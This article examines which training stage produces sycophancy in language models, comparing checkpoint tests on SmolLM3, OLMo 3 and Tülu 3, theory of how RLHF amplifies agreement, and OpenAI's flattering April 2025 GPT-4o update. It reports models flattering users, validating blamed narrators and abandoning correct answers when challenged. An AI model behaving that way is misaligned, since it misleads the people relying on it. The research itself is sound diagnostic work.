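A developer who finds that an assistant reassures narrators whom the forum blamed needs to know which training stage to change. The tendency could come from web text, from the example replies in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or from preference data. Hiring different raters will not help much if the model already learned to flatter everyone from the example replies. Audits of preference data have found only a slight lean towards validation, so it is unclear how much of the tendency the model had before preference training.

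### One test on every checkpoint

Developers can save a copy of a model, or *checkpoint*, after each stage of training and run the same test on every copy. If the prompts, settings and automatic judge stay the same, a large difference between two checkpoints' results must come from the training between them. Most companies release only the finished model, so outsiders can make this comparison only with the few models whose developers publish a checkpoint from every stage.

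Yang and colleagues looked for this stage in three small models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Most of the training data is public, but Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text is not. All three models went through SFT and then preference training with DPO or a close variant. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were then trained on problems whose answers a program can check. SmolLM3's developers instead merged its parameters with those of an earlier checkpoint specialised in long documents.

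Each checkpoint took three tests, and a higher score always means more sycophancy.

- *SycEval* asks 1,000 questions about mathematics and medicine. A simulated user then disputes the answers, sometimes citing an invented journal article. The score is how often the model gives up a correct answer.
- The *opinion test*, which Perez and colleagues published in 2022, has a user state a view on politics, philosophy or language research and ask what the model thinks. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
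- *ELEPHANT* scores here are the average of four rates: validation and indirectness in replies to advice requests, validation of narrators in the 2,000 YTA posts, and acceptance of the framing in the r/Advice statements. Yang and colleagues did not subtract the human rates.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
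| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

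Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because the SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models.

That percentage is a poor guide on the opinion test because a model that ignored the user would still score 50. OLMo 3 gained 21.9 points on this test between the base model and the final one. SFT added 8.0 points, preference training added 2.2, and the last stage, training on problems with checkable answers, added 11.7, so neither SFT nor human preferences can explain most of the rise.

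On SycEval, all three models gave up correct answers most often as base models and less often after SFT. The table doesn't show that an intermediate stage before SFT had cut SmolLM3's rate to 24.5%, and that SFT then more than doubled it. Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would miss this increase and suggest that SFT helped.

### The OLMo 3 result in detail

The ELEPHANT results support the conclusion most clearly. OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9 to 83.9 during SFT, which trains the model on example replies. Preference training added 4.0 points and the final stage subtracted 1.1, so SFT accounted for 31.0 of the 33.9 points gained overall.

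The average combines behaviours that moved in different ways, and it leaves out three of the seven rates that Yang and colleagues measured.

| OLMo 3 7B | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests: validation | 47.1 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Advice requests: indirectness | 58.8 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
| YTA posts: validation | 19.6 | 74.0 | 87.6 | 82.4 |
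| r/Advice statements: accepts framing | 86.2 | 88.8 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| *Average of the four* | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Left out: YTA posts, indirectness | 10.3 | 65.8 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Left out: YTA posts, accepts framing | 95.9 | 87.7 | 70.5 | 74.3 |
| Left out: advice requests, accepts framing | 93.9 | 89.5 | 81.1 | 81.6 |

On the YTA posts, preference training had substantial effects in opposite directions. OLMo 3 became 14 points more likely to validate a blamed narrator and 18 points more likely to be indirect, but 17 points less likely to accept the narrator's framing, so it questioned people's accounts more often but more gently. Averaging all seven rates gives 58.8 for the base model, 82.7 after SFT and 83.9 after preference training, so including the missing rates would not have changed the main result. They are still relevant to how the model treats people in the wrong. Tülu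 3 also became about 16 points more indirect on these posts during preference training, while SmolLM3 became slightly less so.

The base scores are the least certain figures in the table. Base models often rambled or invented further questions, so Yang and colleagues had a judge discard incoherent and unresponsive replies. For OLMo 3, this left 36% of the replies to advice requests and only 15% of those to YTA posts. With every reply included, the base average would be 36.9 instead of 52.9, because incoherent text is rarely comforting. The gain during SFT would then be 47 points, much larger than with the filter, but SFT is the largest step either way.

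Yang and colleagues also asked for one-word verdicts on the pairs of posts that tell a quarrel from both sides. The base models mostly repeated one label, so only the later checkpoints are worth comparing. SmolLM3 cleared both parties in 71.0% of pairs after SFT and in 47.0% after preference training, though it also failed to give a verdict more often at the later stage. The share rose from 81.1% to 87.6% for OLMo 3 and from 97.5% to 99.4% for Tülu 3. Tülu 3 gave nearly the same answer every time, so its result may reflect a bias toward that label rather than leniency.

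SmolLM3's rate then rose again, to 60.5%, when its developers blended the model with the long-document checkpoint, even though that checkpoint cleared both parties in only 0.3% of pairs. Blending uses no training data, but it can evidently change a model's verdicts.

### Scoring the training data

The checkpoints show when a tendency appeared, but not which data produced it. To find that data, Yang and colleagues searched inside each finished model for a direction that corresponds to sycophancy, similar to the moral directions others have found.

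1. They took 450 items from the opinion test and recorded the model's internal numbers at the answer that agreed with the user and at the answer that did not. The average difference between the two is the direction, *v*.
2. They added *v* to the model's internal numbers while it answered 20 prompts that fished for agreement, such as a plan to propose marriage during a friend's wedding vows. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge's sycophancy rating rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3.
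3. They passed samples of the training data through the model and scored each example by

*s* = (*a* − *μ*) · *v*

Here *a* is the model's average internal state while reading the example, and *μ* is the average of *a* over the sampled training data. A positive score means the example lies further towards sycophancy than the average example.

| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT replies, average score | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
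| Preferred replies, average score | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Preferred minus rejected replies | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| SFT examples seen for each preference pair | 43 | 17 | 7 |

The two kinds of data scored about the same on average, and each model saw far more SFT examples. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

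The dataset scores are weaker evidence than the checkpoint results. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 were mathematical word problems and Python exercises. In one typical example, a Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report, and the reply explains how to calculate the percentage change. It is hard to see how this teaches flattery. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words, and that adding a lot of the direction makes a model more inclined to answer "Agree" even when disagreeing would please the user. The direction probably captures a pleasant, cooperative manner along with sycophancy.

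Counting examples is also a doubtful way to compare the two stages, because one preference pair could influence a particular trait more than one SFT example. An SFT example trains the model to imitate everything in a reply, most of which has nothing to do with flattery, while a preference pair trains it on the difference between two replies. The preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones in every family, so the preference data did push the models towards the direction, if only slightly.

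Yang and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit comments from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset through each model. The average comment scored well below both the SFT and the preference data. Some of the low scores must come from style, since people and models write differently. The comment that voters preferred outscored the other in only 52% of pairs, so nothing here suggests that Reddit's voters reward what this direction measures.

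### Who wrote the example replies?

Much of the SFT data for these models consists of replies written by more capable models that had already been through preference training. If raters made an older assistant flattering, and a developer then used its replies as examples, the new model would learn flattery during SFT. The checkpoint method would correctly trace the flattery to SFT but would not show that it began with the raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

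Their own figures contain a small hint. No Robots and OpenAssistant, two SFT datasets for Tülu 3 in which people wrote the replies, both scored below the average training example. The doubts about the direction apply here too, so this is only a reason to run an experiment. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a base model on replies by people and another on an assistant's replies to the same prompts, then give both the ELEPHANT posts. If only the second copy flattered narrators, the example replies would have passed on a habit from the assistant's earlier training.

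### The older account

Most researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the two studies they usually cite. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied gender and blame) found it in several commercial assistants and also found that raters are more likely to prefer a reply that matches the user's views.

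The most careful version of the argument comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from a standard description of training against a reward model. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*,

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp(*β* × *r*(*x*, *y*))

where *r* is the reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes. Replies with a high reward become more common at the expense of the rest. It follows that sycophancy rises if sycophantic replies are over-represented among the model's high-reward replies, and falls if they are under-represented.

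If a model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its replies, and every endorsing reply gets 1 point more reward than every correcting one, training with *β* = 1 raises the rate to 54%. It does this by multiplying the odds of endorsing by e, or about 2.7. The same reward would raise a rate of 90% only to 96%, and a rate of 1% to less than 3%. Training of this kind amplifies what the model already does, as Shapira and colleagues also say. They trace the bias to the reward, and ultimately to the raters.

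They define the raters' bias as the log-odds that raters prefer an endorsing reply to a correcting one, averaged over every possible pairing of the two. If this average is positive and the reward model fits the raters' choices well, the reward will on average favour agreement. The average can be negative even if raters favour agreement in most pairs, because a few pairs in which nearly everyone rejects the endorsing reply can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Likewise, it can be positive even if raters favour agreement in only a minority of pairs.

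Shapira and colleagues measured how common such rewards are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more frequent, and the effect grew with the number of replies to pick from. On the other prompts, the same procedure made the model more truthful. A model that had completed preference training was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

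Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people who share a misconception will prefer replies that confirm it.

### What each side's evidence can settle

Raters do lean towards agreement, and training a model on a reward that favours agreement will make it agree more. Yang and colleagues dispute neither point, and their comparison of preferred with rejected replies supports the first. They dispute that preference training causes most of the sycophancy in a finished assistant. One of the studies usually cited for the older account partly supports them, because Perez and colleagues found that their large base models already sided strongly with users and that preference training changed this little. Yang and colleagues note that later papers often named preference training as the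 cause without testing the earlier stages.

The amplification formula also shows why a small gain late in training can understate a stage's effect. A model that validates 84% of users after SFT can gain at most 16 points in the next stage. Comparing odds avoids this ceiling. SFT multiplied OLMo 3's odds of validating a blamed narrator by about 12, and preference training multiplied them again by about 2.5, a much smaller but still substantial effect. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, preference training lowered the odds.

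The best evidence for the older account in a large commercial model comes from a faulty April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

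So one reward was restraining sycophancy in GPT-4o and another probably increased it, which suggests that the effect of this stage depends on what the developer rewards. The episode doesn't show where the sycophancy that the first reward was restraining came from. It is also weak evidence about paid raters, since the new signal came from users judging answers to their own questions.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update from 2026, provides evidence for the other side from large models. The team trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only SFT and compared them with the public versions. The two sets behaved very similarly on dilemmas about AI conduct, on harmful and harmless requests, and on a programming task that gave them an opportunity to cheat. This partly answers the objection that Yang and colleagues tested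 only small models. But the tests mainly concerned safety rather than quarrels, and the team warns against applying the result to other companies' models.

A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, discusses removing undesirable model outputs from the SFT data, so Gemini also learns partly from replies that models wrote. For both SmolLM3 and Gemini, the evidence suggests that the habit is set during SFT, but its original source is unknown.

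Yang and colleagues also draw a conclusion about responsibility. If preferences cause sycophancy, developers can say that users got what they asked for, but if example replies cause it, developers are responsible because they chose the replies. This holds even if the replies came from an assistant that raters had made sycophantic, because someone still decided to train on them.

### When stated values form

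In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves, which let them vary the data and the algorithm separately. They used four base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 550 questions on 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and climate change. At regular intervals during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. A model's "value" on a topic is the average of these probabilities.

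Two numbers describe how a value changes. *Drift magnitude* is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI assistant, and another on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies. Neither dataset was assembled to teach a view on immigration. In the WildChat copy, the probability of a neutral reply on immigration rose by 0.38, and this took only 9% of the training. In the Alpaca copy, that probability barely changed, while the probability of a supportive reply rose by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets,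 where 72% of the relevant replies in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and reported little or no further change. Their UltraFeedback table is less clear-cut. On climate change, the probability of a supportive reply rose by 0.01 to 0.27, depending on the algorithm. The largest increase exceeds the 0.15 shift that SFT on Alpaca produced for immigration. It would be safer to say that the changes from preference training were smaller than the largest changes from SFT.

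The researchers suspected that the preference data explained the small changes, because the preferred and rejected replies mostly took the same stance and differed in length or tone. To test this, they had a model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supportive replies as preferred in one experiment and the opposing replies as preferred in another. On the same data, three algorithms gave very different results for Llama 3 3B on immigration.

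| Algorithm | Change in supportive replies when raters "prefer" support | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which trains against a reward model | 0.00 | A penalty keeps the model close to its SFT version |
| DPO, which trains directly on the pairs | +0.53 | The push is strongest for stances the SFT model already favours |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO that ignores the SFT version | +0.15 | The push fades once the preferred reply leads by a set margin |

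When the preferred replies expressed opposition, DPO moved the model only partway, and opposition did not become its usual stance. PPO again changed almost nothing, though it moved the model further when the penalty was weaker. An outsider who knows only which preference dataset a company used therefore cannot predict how much training on it changed the model.

These experiments help explain why preference training did so little in Yang and colleagues' checkpoints. A model can't learn a distinction from a training stage if the data for that stage doesn't contain it. In the requests for advice that Cheng and colleagues examined, preferred replies validated the user only slightly more often than rejected ones, so they provided little information about whether to validate. Training on pairs in which one reply excuses the narrator and the other clearly doesn't could have a much larger effect,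 in either direction. However, the experiments concern stated positions on public controversies, and a model's view of immigration may form differently from its habit of comforting people.

### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the starting model affects the reward model's scores. The researchers took ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

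Psychologists have compiled lists of words about *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion*, the forming of relationships (love, family, friendship). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. One developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data, and the Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "Love" while the Llama version gave them to forms of "Freedom". The Llama models also had more communion words than agency words among their ten best answers, averaging 3.7 to 2.3, but the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

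To find out whether the difference was already there before any reward training, Christian and colleagues compared the language models directly. They used the fact that training against a reward makes a reply more probable by an amount that depends on its reward. Running this backwards, one can take any two models and calculate the reward that would have turned the first into the second:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *c*(*x*) + *k* × log( *P*₂(*y* | *x*) / *P*₁(*y* | *x*) )

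Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to reply *y*, *k* sets the scale, and *c* is the same for every reply to a prompt. The formula gives an *implicit reward*, which expresses the differences between the two models as a reward. It works even if neither model was trained from the other.

The raw formula can give high scores to tokens that both models would almost never produce. Suppose that "Freedom" has a probability of 0.02 in Gemma and 0.50 in Llama. The log of the ratio is 3.2. For a meaningless fragment with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a hundred million in Llama, the log of the ratio is 9.2. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" a score of 0.84 and the fragment a score of practically zero.

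With this weighting, "Freedom" was the answer that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model. "Love" was at the other end of the list, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. These models had already learned to follow instructions, but the base versions of the two small ones showed the same split between agency and communion words. The difference must therefore have begun in pretraining, though the study does not identify the text responsible.

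Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data left a smaller gap, and overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. That amount wasn't enough for reward models built on Qwen, which still differed from the other two. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also kept a striking gap, possibly because that team's method is designed to preserve more of the starting model.

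Giving one-word answers to broad questions is very different from judging a quarrel, and Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with these reward models to see how the assistants' advice changed. Still, the result makes any checkpoint test harder to interpret. If a model starts to praise independence more often during preference training, the raters may have preferred that, or the reward model may have a bias left over from its own pretraining. A developer can distinguish these explanations by training a second reward model on the same rater choices, starting from a different pretrained model.

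### What to measure at each stage

A developer has what outside researchers lack, including the unpublished checkpoints and the reward model. The table applies the findings above to a test built on forum posts.

| Stage | What to measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The probability of each verdict with and without the story, and the share of usable replies | A constant label is not a judgment, and discarding bad replies can move the score by many points |
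| Example replies | Rates of validation, indirectness and blame, listed separately for replies by people and by each model | SFT was the largest step on ELEPHANT, and the examples may carry an older assistant's habits |
| After SFT | The full test, including quarrels told from both sides | Later gains need a starting point |
| Preference pairs | How often the two replies differ in the behaviour, and which one raters choose when they do | Without a contrast, the data cannot correct the tendency |
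| Reward model | Scores for matched replies that do and do not excuse the narrator, on two different starting models | A bias may come from the raters or from pretraining |
| After preference training | The full test again, with each behaviour reported separately | Opposite changes can cancel out in an average |
| After every later step, including blending | The full test again | OLMo 3's largest gain on the opinion test came after preference training |

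Testing the reward model separately can reveal a problem before the assistant changes. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the sign of the reward gap on a prompt predicted whether further selection would make the answers more or less sycophantic. For AITA posts, one could write two replies of equal length and warmth, one that blames the narrator and one that doesn't, and see which the reward model scores higher. Doing this for posts the forum judged YTA and for posts it judged NTA would distinguish a preference for excusing narrators from a preference for the right verdict.

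Differences of a few points between checkpoints may be due to chance. The margins of error that Yang and colleagues give, usually one or two points on ELEPHANT, account for the choice of posts but not for random variation between training runs. Each developer trained each model once, and a second run with the same data might have scored a few points higher or lower. This variation could explain the average rise of 4.2 points after preference training, but it almost certainly doesn't explain the 31 points that OLMo 3 gained during SFT.

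If the measurements suggest that the disposition comes from the example replies in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, the developer can remove the worst replies and fine-tune the model again on the rest. According to Google DeepMind, filtering SFT data in this way often works surprisingly poorly, so the developer has to repeat the test to check whether the new model is franker.

Having the test in place before release also matters. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems in 2025, but none of the checks a new version had to pass measured sycophancy. The general evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released the update even though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
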